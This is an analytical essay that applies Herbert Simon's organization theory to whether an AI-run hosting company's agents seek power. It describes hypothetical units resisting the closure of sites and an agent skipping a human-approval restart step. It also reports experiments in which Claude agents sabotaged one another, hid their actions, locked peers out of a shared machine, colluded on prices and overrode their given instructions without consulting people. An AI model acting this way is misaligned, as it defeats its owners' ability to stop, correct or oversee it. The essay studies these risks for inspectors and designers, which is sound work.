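In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a precise meaning to "nearly independent". He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and an identical room next door has cubicles at 14 and 8. After a few hours, the first room will be close to 25 degrees throughout and the second close to 11. After several days, both will be close to 18.

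Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, the others affect it only through totals or averages, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. The boundaries between departments work like the walls between rooms, because most employees deal mainly with a few colleagues.

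In a given week, the legal unit doesn't need to know which of two suppliers the capacity unit prefers. Over several years, it does need to know how many supply contracts the company has signed, but it can still ignore most of the purchases behind them. The orchestrator can also coordinate the units using a few summary figures. But the company became hard to stop gradually, through the combination of the sales unit's hospital contracts and the reliability unit's backups, so someone who examined either unit for a week would probably notice nothing wrong.

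The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's article, considered near-decomposability a little optimistic. The connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in any general way. In the hosting company, closing one backup site might be easy, but closing all of them could be very hard if each site can restart the others.

Nested parts are not proof that anyone divided up a goal. Simon tells a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart at every interruption, while Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts and then combines them. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, the average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row is

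(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

This comes to about 2.3 million attempts for one of Tempus's watches. Hora needs about 10.6 attempts for each of his 111 pieces, or about 1,170 in all, so he is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000, which is wrong by a factor of two according to a set of reading questions from MIT. Simon's point holds with either figure, and he stresses that it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Complex forms can arise from simple ones at random, and the stable ones last. An AI organization could therefore have nested units because that arrangement survived many failures, even if no orchestrator derived it from the whole goal.

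### Two rounds of factoring

The hosting company's orchestrator does derive its units from the whole goal. In the first round of factoring, it identifies four things that could lose the company customers or interrupt their service (server shortages, technical faults, a lack of new sign-ups and legal disputes) and creates a unit to deal with each. It needs the whole goal for this step because it has to judge whether the four subgoals are enough and how much of one to sacrifice for another. If it tells the capacity unit to keep the chance of a shortage below 0.1%, it hasn't yet told the unit to acquire compute. The unit could comply by buying or leasing servers, making the software more efficient or asking the sales unit to slow down.

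In the second round, the capacity unit divides its job among a forecasting agent, a purchasing agent and an agent that schedules workloads. The forecasting agent expects customers to need 10,000 servers by the time a new order could arrive, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If its errors follow a normal distribution, the unit needs 13,090 servers to meet the 0.1% limit, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the expected need. It has 10,000, and buying is the cheapest way to get the rest, so it tells the purchasing agent to buy 3,090. The subgoal "acquire compute" first appears in this instruction. The capacity unit needed the 0.1% limit, the forecast and some prices to reach this decision, but not the whole goal. The purchasing agent needs only a quantity, a deadline and a budget.

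Now suppose deliveries take four times as long. If demand changes independently from month to month, the standard deviation doubles, and so does the reserve, to 6,180 servers. The longer delivery time accounts for the whole increase, but an outside observer might suspect that the company had started seeking power.

The size of the reserve also depends on the orchestrator's limit. With a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%, the original reserve would have been about 2,330 servers, or 760 fewer. To choose between the two limits, the orchestrator had to weigh fewer shortages against other uses of the money. The capacity unit receives the result as a single number.

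### A goal made of constraints

In his 1964 article "On the Concept of Organizational Goal", Simon argued that an organization's goal consists largely of such limits. Its decisions have to satisfy a set of constraints, and the set describes the goal better than any single constraint does. Which constraint people call "the goal" may be a matter of convenience.

For example, suppose the hosting company spends $100 a year to serve each customer. Without backups the service is down for eight hours a year, and each layer of backups costs $1 million and halves the downtime. If the company wants as many customers as possible with a budget of $12 million and at most two hours of downtime, it will buy two layers and serve 100,000 customers. It will do the same if it wants as little downtime as possible with the same budget and at least 100,000 customers, or if it wants to spend as little as possible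 while serving 100,000 customers with at most two hours of downtime. So nobody could tell from the plan which of the three (customers, downtime or spending) was the goal and which were constraints.

The company can divide these requirements among its agents. The sales unit can be responsible for the number of customers, the reliability unit for downtime and a finance agent for the budget, and none of them needs to know the other two figures. TheorizeIt's reference article *Administrative behavior, theory of* similarly describes profit as a requirement that firms must meet, beyond which they give priority to other goals. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) includes a passage from Simon's earlier book that compares administration to acting. A good actor has to know and play one role, and the performance also depends on the quality of the play.

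An organization can even balance its goals in a way that no one chose. Simon describes the head of a recreation department who wants to improve children's health, occupy their free time and prevent delinquency, but never weighs these aims against one another. If the program emphasizes athletics for teenage boys, it gives that aim weight in practice, whether or not the head intended it. The department's spending then reflects definite priorities that may not be represented anywhere. This counts against premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal must represent the whole goal.

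Premise 3 is more plausible when the constraints conflict. If the hosting company's budget falls to $11 million, it can serve 90,000 customers with two hours of downtime or 100,000 with four. The sales and reliability units each know which option would break their own constraint, but neither can work out which would be worse for the company. Simon discusses a similar problem at the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that provided relief during the Depression by employing people on public works. If relief and construction had conflicted, the agency would have had to weigh them as means to a more general end instead of treating them as ends in themselves. A fixed rule, such as "cut growth before reliability", can settle a conflict without representing the general end, but only if the rule's author anticipated that conflict. An organization without such a rule needs someone who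 can consult the whole goal, or a way for its units to bargain.

The essay *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* argues that Simon credited organizations with too much coherence. It proposes that organizations are "locally rational" but "rarely coherent over the whole organization", because their members have mixed motives and their departments don't share enough information. If so, the constraints in a real company may not add up to an objective its owners would recognize. The company could still gain a great deal of power, but it would be hard to argue that it sought that power to serve the whole goal.

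### Whether an orchestrator that orders compute is power-seeking

Suppose now that the orchestrator does the forecasting itself and writes "acquire compute" in the capacity unit's instructions. The orchestrator represents the whole goal and has chosen power as a means, so by premise 4 it is itself power-seeking, even though it only delegates the work, will own none of the servers and wants nothing for itself.

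People in several ordinary jobs reason this way. A financial adviser might urge a client to build up savings, but the client decides, and few people would say that the adviser is seeking wealth. A planner has more influence, because others carry out the plan. In one of Simon's examples, a ship's design limits and guides the work of the people who build it, but the designer has no further control over the ship after handing over the drawings. A chief executive who orders more servers will usually check that they arrive, look for another source if they don't, and decide how to use them.

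There is a good case that the orchestrator is not power-seeking. When people call someone power-hungry, they usually mean that the person wants power for himself. In a passage that Simonsen quotes, Simon says employees accept an organization's decisions in return for incentives that generally have little to do with its objective. A manager can therefore order servers without caring whether the company has any. If the owners replaced the orchestrator, the company would keep the servers, and the old orchestrator would have lost nothing it wanted. The decision may not even be the orchestrator's own. Simon held that almost no decision in an organization is the work of one individual, and the order for servers might depend on the owners' objective, the sales unit's figures and the legal unit's advice. Calling this orchestrator power-seeking would also mean describing every accountant who recommends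 a cash reserve that way, and the term would then no longer help inspectors find anything dangerous.

On the other hand, neither the definition of power-seeking nor the worry behind it requires selfishness. Bostrom's paperclip maker gathers resources only to make paperclips. Delegation doesn't seem to matter much either, since the major in Simon's example is responsible for the attack even though someone else fires the gun. If the capacity unit accepts its instructions without asking whether they are wise, the orchestrator may be the only agent that considered whether the company should have more compute. The orchestrator also controls the servers, whoever legally owns them, as long as it can assign them to new tasks.

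The argument for calling the orchestrator power-seeking is weak if it works like an adviser and stronger if it works like a chief executive, even though both may reason about means and ends in exactly the same way. Premise 4 must therefore also require that the part that chooses power directs its acquisition. An engineer can check this with the rerouting test. After a blocked purchase, an adviser will do nothing more, a planner will wait until someone asks for a new plan, and an orchestrator that is in charge will look for another route.

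Another experiment would help show whether the orchestrator wants power for itself. The owners could offer to put all the servers under a different orchestrator that would pursue the same objective equally well. An orchestrator that cared only about the objective would have no reason to object. If the current orchestrator objected, it might want to keep control for its own sake, or it might doubt that its replacement was as good as the owners said.

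Premise 4 still doesn't apply to the orchestrator that only set a limit on shortages, because the capacity unit made the choice to acquire compute. It did so to stay within the limit. The unit is power-seeking by the definition, so the argument's conclusion that some part of the organization seeks power is true in this case. But the unit seeks power for a subgoal, and an inspector who read its reasoning would find only ordinary stock control.

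## Means-end knowledge stored in procedures and plan libraries

The capacity unit calculated that the company needed 3,090 more servers. Suppose instead that an engineer who understood the owners' objective did this calculation once, wrote "keep 3,090 servers in reserve" in a procedure, and left the company. An agent that has never seen the objective now reads the procedure and places the orders. The purchases still serve the whole goal because the engineer chose the number with customers and downtime in mind.

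Premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal, could be a claim about the past or the present. The claim about the past is true here because the engineer did represent the whole goal, but the claim about the present is false because nobody still in the company needs to know what the reserve is for. Inspectors need the claim about the present to be true, because they can't retrain an engineer who has left. So it matters how much an organization can do with means-end knowledge that somebody worked out earlier.

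### Routines as an organization's memory

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as running largely on standard operating procedures, which are rules for doing tasks, keeping records and passing on information. One department store they studied priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 would sell for $19.95. A computer model built from this rule predicted about 95% of a sample of prices to the penny. The rule leaves a margin of roughly 40%, which presumably helped the store make a profit, but a clerk could apply it without knowing that the store wanted a profit.

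Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as learning by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A routine can preserve the conclusion of such an inference without the evidence for it. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), use "routine" for all regular and predictable behavior in a firm, from production techniques to hiring. They treat routines as the firm's memory, which the firm maintains mainly by continuing to carry them out. They also compare the role of routines to that of genes in biological evolution, in a passage Patelli quotes in *Do Incentives Affect Routinized Behavior?*. The comparison suits the engineer's procedure because a gene can carry a solution without any description of the problem.

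This way of talking can hide where the knowledge is. Simon (1989) warned in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* against saying that an organization "knows" something without specifying who knows it or which file contains it, because the knowledge may not be available where somebody needs it. In the organizations Simon studied, most knowledge was in people's heads and only a little was on paper or in computers. When employees left, they took knowledge with them, and the organization lost useful habits as readily as obsolete ones.

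In an AI organization, by contrast, procedures are likely to be stored mostly in files and model weights, and replacing an agent erases neither. The hosting company therefore loses less knowledge when an agent is replaced, but it also won't eventually drop an outdated reserve through forgetting.

A group of people may also keep a pattern after everyone who knew the reason for it has left. Simon describes an experiment with two groups of five. In one, everyone communicates through a leader, while in the other, the members form a circle and communicate only with their neighbors. After both groups have practiced a task, the experimenter lets members communicate with anyone in their group, then swaps members one at a time until each group consists entirely of people from the other. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original communication pattern. He believed someone had run the experiment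 but couldn't find the results, so this remains a prediction.

### A card game for two

Better evidence comes from a laboratory game. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play "Target the Two", which uses the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each player holds one card that the other can't see. The other four cards lie on the board, two of them face down, and one of the face-up cards is in a position called the target. The pair must get the two of hearts onto the target.

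On each turn, a player exchanges their card for one on the board or passes. Colorkeeper may exchange with the target only a card of the same suit, and Numberkeeper only a card of the same number. The experimenters paid each pair jointly for finishing quickly and in few moves. Wollersheim and Heimeriks explain in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities* that Cohen and Bacdayan later had the players swap roles and made the two of clubs the goal.

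A deal from a replication by Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, shows how the players divide the work. Colorkeeper starts with the two of hearts but can't place it, because the target holds the three of clubs. The shortest solution that any pair found takes four moves:

1. Colorkeeper puts the two of hearts on the board and takes the two of clubs.
2. Numberkeeper picks up the two of hearts.
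3. Colorkeeper places the two of clubs on the target.
4. Numberkeeper exchanges it for the two of hearts.

Five of the 32 pairs found this solution, and one pair was still playing after 20 moves. Colorkeeper's part amounts to a rule like "get the two of clubs and put it on the target", which doesn't mention the card that both players want there.

Egidi concluded that players did not hold all the knowledge a supervisor would need to direct the best play. They remembered a few personal rules for what to do when they saw a certain card or their partner made a certain move. Together these rules produced sequences of moves that looked like the execution of a single plan, although nobody had planned them. But both players knew the goal from the start, so the game shows that a plan can be spread over several people, not that the goal can be missing from all of them.

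Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs of a routine: reliability, speed, repeated sequences of moves and occasional use of a poor sequence. They found the pattern they expected, and argued that each player stored a share of the routine in procedural memory, the kind of memory people use to ride a bicycle. Procedural memory works fast and fades slowly, but people find its contents hard to put into words. It can also trigger a routine at the wrong time. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen 2012) retells a story from the Cuban missile crisis about Soviet soldiers who were ordered to land in Havana in civilian clothes to avoid detection. They wore the clothes, but formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

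Later experiments with the game tested whether players keep using a familiar solution when it is no longer the best. Most deals have two possible solutions, depending on which player places the final card, and the faster one varies with the deal. Patelli gave pairs 15 deals that favored one solution, then 27 mixed deals. Pairs who split their winnings equally used the favored solution 92% of the time at first and still used it 75% of the time afterwards. In *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022), 480 visitors to an Italian music festival played both roles alone, and again several kept using a familiar solution after it had stopped being the best. This suggests that some of the rigidity comes from individual habit, not only from the difficulty of coordinating with a partner.

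Sticking to the habit sometimes worked better. Among players who had learned the first solution poorly, those who stuck to one solution did better than those who experimented. Among the experts, those who experimented were slower but needed fewer moves. Wollersheim and Heimeriks then combined pairs into groups of four. Groups whose pairs had coped well with the earlier change of roles chose more suitable sequences and deliberated more.

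Players knew the goal but still followed rules that served it badly. This is important for premise 3 because their knowledge of the goal did not always guide their actions.

### Hierarchical task networks

Some AI planners have no representation of the goal. A classical planner receives a description of a desired state and searches for actions that would bring it about. A hierarchical task network planner instead receives a task and a library of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. Each method has preconditions, facts that must hold before the planner may use it. Tasks that don't need to be broken down further are primitive actions, like sending an order.

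The hosting company's engineer might write this library:

| Task | Preconditions | What replaces the task |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent outage | A site has a fault | Move its work elsewhere, then repair it |
| Prevent outage | No site has a fault | Reserve spare capacity, then test the backups |
| Reserve spare capacity | At least 3,090 servers are idle | Nothing |
| Reserve spare capacity | Fewer are idle, and buying is legal | Order the shortfall |
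| Reserve spare capacity | Fewer are idle, and buying is illegal | Lease the shortfall |

Suppose that no site has a fault, 2,000 servers are idle, and buying is legal. The planner starts with the task "prevent outage". The first method doesn't apply, so it uses the second, which splits the task into "reserve spare capacity" and "test the backups". It takes these in order. The fourth row of the table applies to "reserve spare capacity" and gives the primitive action "order 1,090 servers". The planner checks that this action is possible, for instance that the budget covers it, and adds the order to its description of the world. It then moves on to the backups. If it reaches a task for which no method works, it goes back to its last choice and tries another method.

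This library contains no statement that the company wants customers. The planner uses "prevent outage" only as a label, although it sounds like the other half of the owners' objective. The planner would produce the same plan if the engineer renamed it "task 7" throughout. It would also keep producing that plan after the owners decided to close the company, until somebody edited the library.

The planner does reason, since it chooses among methods and checks whether later steps will be possible. The engineer gave it leasing as an alternative to buying servers, so it can appear to find its own way around a regulator's ban on purchases. If the regulator banned leasing too, the planner would return no plan. The engineer also made the judgment that idle servers help keep customers, and the planner never needs to repeat it.

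### Goals compiled into circuits

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the research institute SRI International, developed ways to remove even the task names. A designer describes the environment and the desired behavior in a formal language, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit that connects a robot's sensors to its motors. In Kaelbling's 1988 program Gapps, the designer states a top-level goal and supplies rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The program applies these rules before the robot runs, until only conditions and actions remain.

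For the reserve, the result might be two lines of logic:

order = (idle < 3,090) AND (buying legal) AND NOT (delivery pending)

lease = (idle < 3,090) AND NOT (buying legal) AND NOT (delivery pending)

A circuit can compute both in a fixed, very short time. It has no list of tasks and doesn't search for anything. The designer's goal appears in the specification, but not in the finished machine.

Rosenschein also defined what it means for such a machine to know something. A state of the machine carries the information that something is true if it is true in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. So if the idle-server gauge is reliable, the wire that signals "fewer than 3,090" carries the information that the reserve is low, although the circuit contains no sentence saying so. A designer can use this definition to prove things about what the machine knows and does. But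 the machine still doesn't represent the goal, because no state of the circuit stands for keeping customers online and guides its actions toward that.

A machine without a goal can still respond to its surroundings. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, says that a robot is not reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its operations have their intended effects. If an order fails to arrive and somebody resets the "delivery pending" signal, the circuit above orders again because the gauge still reads low. An observer who saw it keep ordering might easily think it wanted the servers.

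Unlike the circuit, the robot in Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, explicitly represented its beliefs, desires and intentions, and could reason about them. An engineer can look for a goal in a robot like that and change it. To give the circuit a new goal, the engineer has to change the specification and recompile it, which is a problem if the company no longer has the specification.

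### How large a complete set of reactions must be

Someone might accept this for a single reserve but doubt that it could work for an entire company. AI researchers had a version of this dispute in the late 1980s. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed that a planner should prepare an action for every situation in advance, producing one "universal plan" that compactly represents every classical plan. The environment then determines which part of the plan the robot executes. If someone sabotages the robot's work, the robot already has an action for the resulting situation.

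Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that the table of situations and actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. The argument comes down to counting. With *n* yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ situations, and with *k* possible actions there are *k* to the power 2ⁿ ways to fill in the table. Describing a typical one of these takes about

2ⁿ × log₂ k bits

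A table that stores one of two actions for every combination of 30 true-or-false facts takes up about 134 megabytes, which is easy to store today. With 60 facts, it takes up about 144 million gigabytes. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to observe its situation and think before it acts.

But useful plans are not typical tables. The rule for ordering servers depends on three facts, so it stays the same size however many other facts the company records. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, argued that Ginsberg had wrongly extended the objection to systems like Pengi, which Chapman had developed with Philip Agre. He described a similar system, Blockhead, that efficiently solves a problem Ginsberg had presented as infeasible for universal plans. The disagreement was also narrower than it looked, because Ginsberg acknowledged that Agre, Chapman and others expected only an approximation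 to a universal plan, while Schoppers seemed to think that a completely accurate one was possible.

Ginsberg was probably right that no company could write down a good response to everything that might happen to it. If so, some agents have to reason while they work. But they might only reason about how to get servers delivered or which site to repair, so his point isn't enough to save premise 3. The size of the table of responses doesn't settle whether unforeseen situations require an agent that represents the whole goal.

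### Runbooks and skill files

Companies that run online services keep runbooks, which are written procedures for events like a failed server or a sudden rise in traffic. Developers now give AI agents similar documents. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced Agent Skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and reference material. At the start of a job the agent loads only the name and a short description of each skill, and it opens the full instructions when a description seems to fit the task. Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually write and revise skills themselves.

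The arrangement resembles Simon's older account of expertise, which compared an expert's memory to an indexed encyclopedia. A cue such as a symptom brings to mind a disease and its treatments. Simon thought of an organization's memory as a vast collection of such indexes. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, noted that plans made of prepared reactions are closely related to these condition-action systems. In all of them, the knowledge of what to do can be separated from the knowledge of why.

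Unlike a circuit, a language model that follows a runbook has been trained on a lot of text about why companies do things. If the file says only "keep 3,090 servers in reserve", the model may well infer that the reserve protects customers. It may need to make such inferences, since procedures are rarely complete. Egidi observes that people seldom know their organization's procedures in detail and recreate the missing parts as they go. An agent that does the same will draw on some idea of what the procedure is for, even if the file never states that purpose.

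So the agent may still reason from the goal even if the file doesn't mention it. An engineer could test this by giving two copies of the agent the same runbook and telling only one of them that suppliers now deliver within days. If both order the same number of servers, the agent is following the step. If the informed copy orders fewer or asks whether the figure is still right, it is using the reason behind the step. That reason might still be the risk of a shortage rather than the owners' whole objective.

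A file can prescribe an agent's behavior or the premises of its decisions, depending on how the author writes it. Simon held that a role in an organization prescribes the premises, not the behavior. "Order 1,090 servers" fixes the behavior, while the orchestrator's 0.1% limit on shortages would leave the agent to work out the means.

### When the reason for a step has lapsed

If premise 3 requires only that something represented the whole goal at some time, it is true of the engineer's procedure, the method library and the compiled circuit. It may not be true of every routine, since a company can adopt a habit by chance and keep it because it works. Even where this weaker premise is true, it shows only that somebody once reasoned from the goal to acquiring the servers. The argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 4 requires a part that chooses power and directs its acquisition,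 and an engineer who has left is no longer directing anything.

The company's purchases might still count as power-seeking. The company buys servers because they are useful for its goal, in the sense that the engineer wrote the rule for that reason. A critic could answer that the reason was the engineer's and that the company now has only a habit. As long as conditions stay as the engineer expected, both descriptions predict the same behavior, and the procedure works as well as a planner would and costs less.

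They behave differently when conditions change. If deliveries become four times as fast, for example, the company needs only half the reserve, or 1,545 servers. A planner guided by the whole goal would get rid of the other half if the servers were expensive to keep. An agent that follows the procedure will keep all 3,090 and replace any that break. The company then fails the stopping test, although every agent in it is following its instructions.

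The engineer could have anticipated faster deliveries by writing a formula that includes the delivery time. But that formula wouldn't account for a contract change that lets customers move to another host during a shortage, which might make most of the reserve pointless. Each refinement covers more situations but still leaves out others that the author didn't think of.

Writing down the reason also helps, as in "keep 3,090 servers in reserve while deliveries take this long". The agent can then notice when the condition no longer holds and respond, if it is able to check and has permission to act. Without the reason, an agent that is good at guessing may drop a rule that is still needed. Suppose the runbook requires a person to approve every restart of a backup site. An agent might conclude that the step dates from when the software was unreliable, and skip it to save a few minutes of downtime.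 If the owners had actually included the step so that a site they closed would stay closed, the agent would have removed one of their few ways to stop the company.

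## Subgoals that become standing mandates of specialized units

A unit has a standing mandate when it holds a subgoal permanently, with no rule for dropping the subgoal when it stops serving the whole goal. If the subgoal becomes outdated, the unit can do more than an agent that follows an outdated procedure, because the unit will look for new ways to serve the subgoal, while the agent does only what the procedure lists.

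The hosting company's reliability unit could acquire a standing mandate without anyone making an obvious mistake. The orchestrator notices that customers leave after outages, so it creates a unit to keep the service running. Because that instruction is too vague to check, the orchestrator sends a test signal to each of the company's five sites every minute and scores the unit by the average share of signals that get an answer. The unit usually scores 99.99%. A year later the owners install a new orchestrator, which inherits the unit and its score but not the notes about why customers left.

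Then all the customers of one site move elsewhere. The site no longer helps anyone, but it still counts for a fifth of the score. If the owners close it, every signal to it will go unanswered and the score will fall to about 80%, a far bigger drop than any storm or software fault causes. The unit therefore has a strong reason to keep the site open. It might argue against the closure, find other work for the site, or set a second site to restart it. Nobody gave the unit instructions about closures. It resists them because the score treats a closed site as one that fails to answer. An engineer could prevent this by dropping closed sites from the average, but would have to foresee the problem.

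### Why departments lose sight of the larger purpose

The sociologist Merton described this process in human organizations in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), about officials who come to treat rules as ends in themselves. He called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". For example, American officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole, because his voyage to Antarctica had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States. He had spent that time on an American expedition.

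Merton argued that a bureaucracy depends on predictable conduct and therefore instills more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be. Officials then become devoted to the rules themselves instead of the organization's aims. Pensions and promotion by seniority encourage them to be cautious, and pride in their craft makes them resist changes that others impose. They may also defend themselves as a group. Merton cites a report that officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior sometimes withhold information, or deliver more documents than the superior can read or even sign.

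Much of this explanation doesn't obviously apply to AI units, which have no pensions to protect. But the safety margin may have a counterpart in how developers train models to follow instructions reliably across many jobs. This training could make an agent stick to its instructions in the rare job where it should have questioned them.

Philip Selznick, who studied under Merton, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on feelings. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he observes that running an organization creates problems with no necessary connection to its professed goals. These problems take up more and more of the members' time, until "from the point of view of actual behaviour" they have replaced those goals. The same could happen to an AI unit that spends all its working time on test signals, whether or not it cares about anything.

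Selznick also thought that organizations have stable needs and ways of defending themselves. Betz (1964) notes in *Philip Selznick* that many critics accused Selznick of treating the organization as if it were a real thing in its own right. The criticism matters here because saying that a company "needs" to survive doesn't identify which of its agents acts to preserve it. But Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, did identify a specific part of the organization, its agriculture department. The agency won local support by running its farm program through the region's agricultural colleges. The department then took the colleges' side in internal disputes and fought the agency's policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

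*Organizations*, the book in which March and Simon introduced factoring, describes how people come to identify with subgoals. People notice what bears on their own task and interpret the rest to fit. They talk mostly to colleagues with the same task, and the division of labor determines what information reaches them. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, points out that this narrowing is partly deliberate, since organizations design tasks so that each person has fewer things to attend to. An AI organization can narrow an agent's view more completely than an employer can narrow a person's. A human engineer in the reliability department still reads the news and has lunch with the sales staff, while an agent may see only its instructions, the signals from the sites and messages from agents with the same job.

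### What executives noticed in the same case

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon tested the idea in 1958 on 23 executives from one large manufacturing company. The executives read the same long description of a steel company and wrote down its most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first. Their instructor had reminded them in earlier sessions to think like the head of the company. Even so, five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives said the company needed to clarify its organization, compared with four of the other 18. The three who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

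If department had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3.5% chance that at least five of the ten people who named sales came from the sales department. Three of the four accounting executives also named sales, and all three had jobs that involved analyzing product profitability. This suggests that the executives' daily work mattered more than the name of their department. But the sample was tiny, and the study doesn't rule out that people chose careers that fit an outlook they already had.

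Later studies found less narrowness. Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, measured managers' entire work histories and their beliefs, then gave them a decision with no clear structure. The managers "did not emerge as simple-minded information processors". Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in the field study *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that top executives' experience in a particular business function did not affect which changes they perceived in their organization's environment.

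Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both the original experiment and Walsh's, and concluded that the different procedures had probably produced the different results. Managers perceive more broadly when a researcher encourages them to identify more problems. Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one, so the executives in 1958 may have seen the other problems but ranked them lower. For the hosting company, this means an orchestrator that asks each unit for its single most urgent problem will probably get departmental answers, and might learn more by asking for ten.

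Units may also fail to volunteer what they know. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four shared favored the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together favored the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could evidently reason from the facts, but most groups failed to bring them together. Similarly, the sales unit may know that a site has no customers while the reliability unit goes on protecting it.

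### A third candidate for the power-seeker

An agent in a power-seeking organization can seek power even when the orchestrator does not. The capacity unit that bought servers to stay within its limit on shortages was one example, and the reliability unit is another. The reliability unit compares ways of keeping its score high, chooses control over the empty site as a means, and directs the work of keeping that control, although no state in it represents the number of customers.

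An inspector who accepts premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal, could easily miss such a unit. The inspector would search every agent for a plan to serve the owners' objective and find it in the orchestrator, which may have done nothing worrying.

The stopping test can identify such a unit if the inspector runs it twice. The inspector first makes the site useless to customers without changing the score, then removes the site from the score. A unit that kept the site for the customers' sake would give it up after the first change, while one that kept it for its mandate would give it up only after the second. If the unit still keeps the site, it may be acting out of habit or for a reason the inspector hasn't found.

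When a specialized unit seeks more resources, the result is usually an ordinary budget fight that the company survives, because other departments want the same money and a manager eventually intervenes. But a narrow mandate doesn't itself limit how much a unit might seek. Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips can find a use for almost unlimited resources, and a unit with a target of 99.99% can always find one more failure to guard against.

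### Three agents and one codebase

The migration experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows agents acting this way. In each episode, the researchers started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite the same software, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. None of the agents knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

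With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised their actions. In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the shared machine. Other episodes ended when all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or time ran out during the conflict.

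With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. Anthropic attributes the older models' behavior to repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the successful episodes, agents recognized that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They apologized in notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

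Mythos 5 was less restrained than the 98% figure implies, because the figure reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

The lockouts fit the definition of power-seeking because the agents took control of the machine to stop interference with their task. One agent's written reasoning makes this motive fairly explicit. The agent considered revoking the others' access, noted that this might harm real colleagues, and weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the software unusable. It pursued control of the machine as a subgoal of the migration.

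But the experiment is not evidence of power-seeking by an organization. The three agents had no common objective, no orchestrator, and no assigned complementary roles. Any control one agent gained came from the other two, so a lockout did not make the group as a whole more powerful. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents conflicting instructions. They had seen similar behavior in real use, but the results don't show how often an orchestrator would accidentally give its units incompatible tasks.

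The truces show that these agents did not always treat their instructions as standing mandates. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their assigned task. One agent privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but favored its own language. The contests ended the fighting, but the agents decided whose instructions to follow without consulting the people who had given them.

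### When the units' gains add up

Other experiments by Anthropic show that narrow goals can combine in very different ways. In one, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In standard theory, such sellers undercut one another until no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. In another experiment, agents competing to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

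The sellers' efforts added up because each seller earned more when the others kept their prices high. The queue agents' efforts canceled out because any place one agent took was lost to the others.

The hosting company's reliability and legal units could combine in either way. Suppose the owners want to close the company, and need 18 months to get out of the legal unit's supply contracts and 6 months to shut down the reliability unit's sites. If the contracts require every site to stay open until the last contract ends, closing takes 24 months, and any delay from either unit lengthens the total. If the owners can do both jobs at once, closing takes 18 months, and the reliability unit could double the time needed to shut down its sites without delaying the closure.

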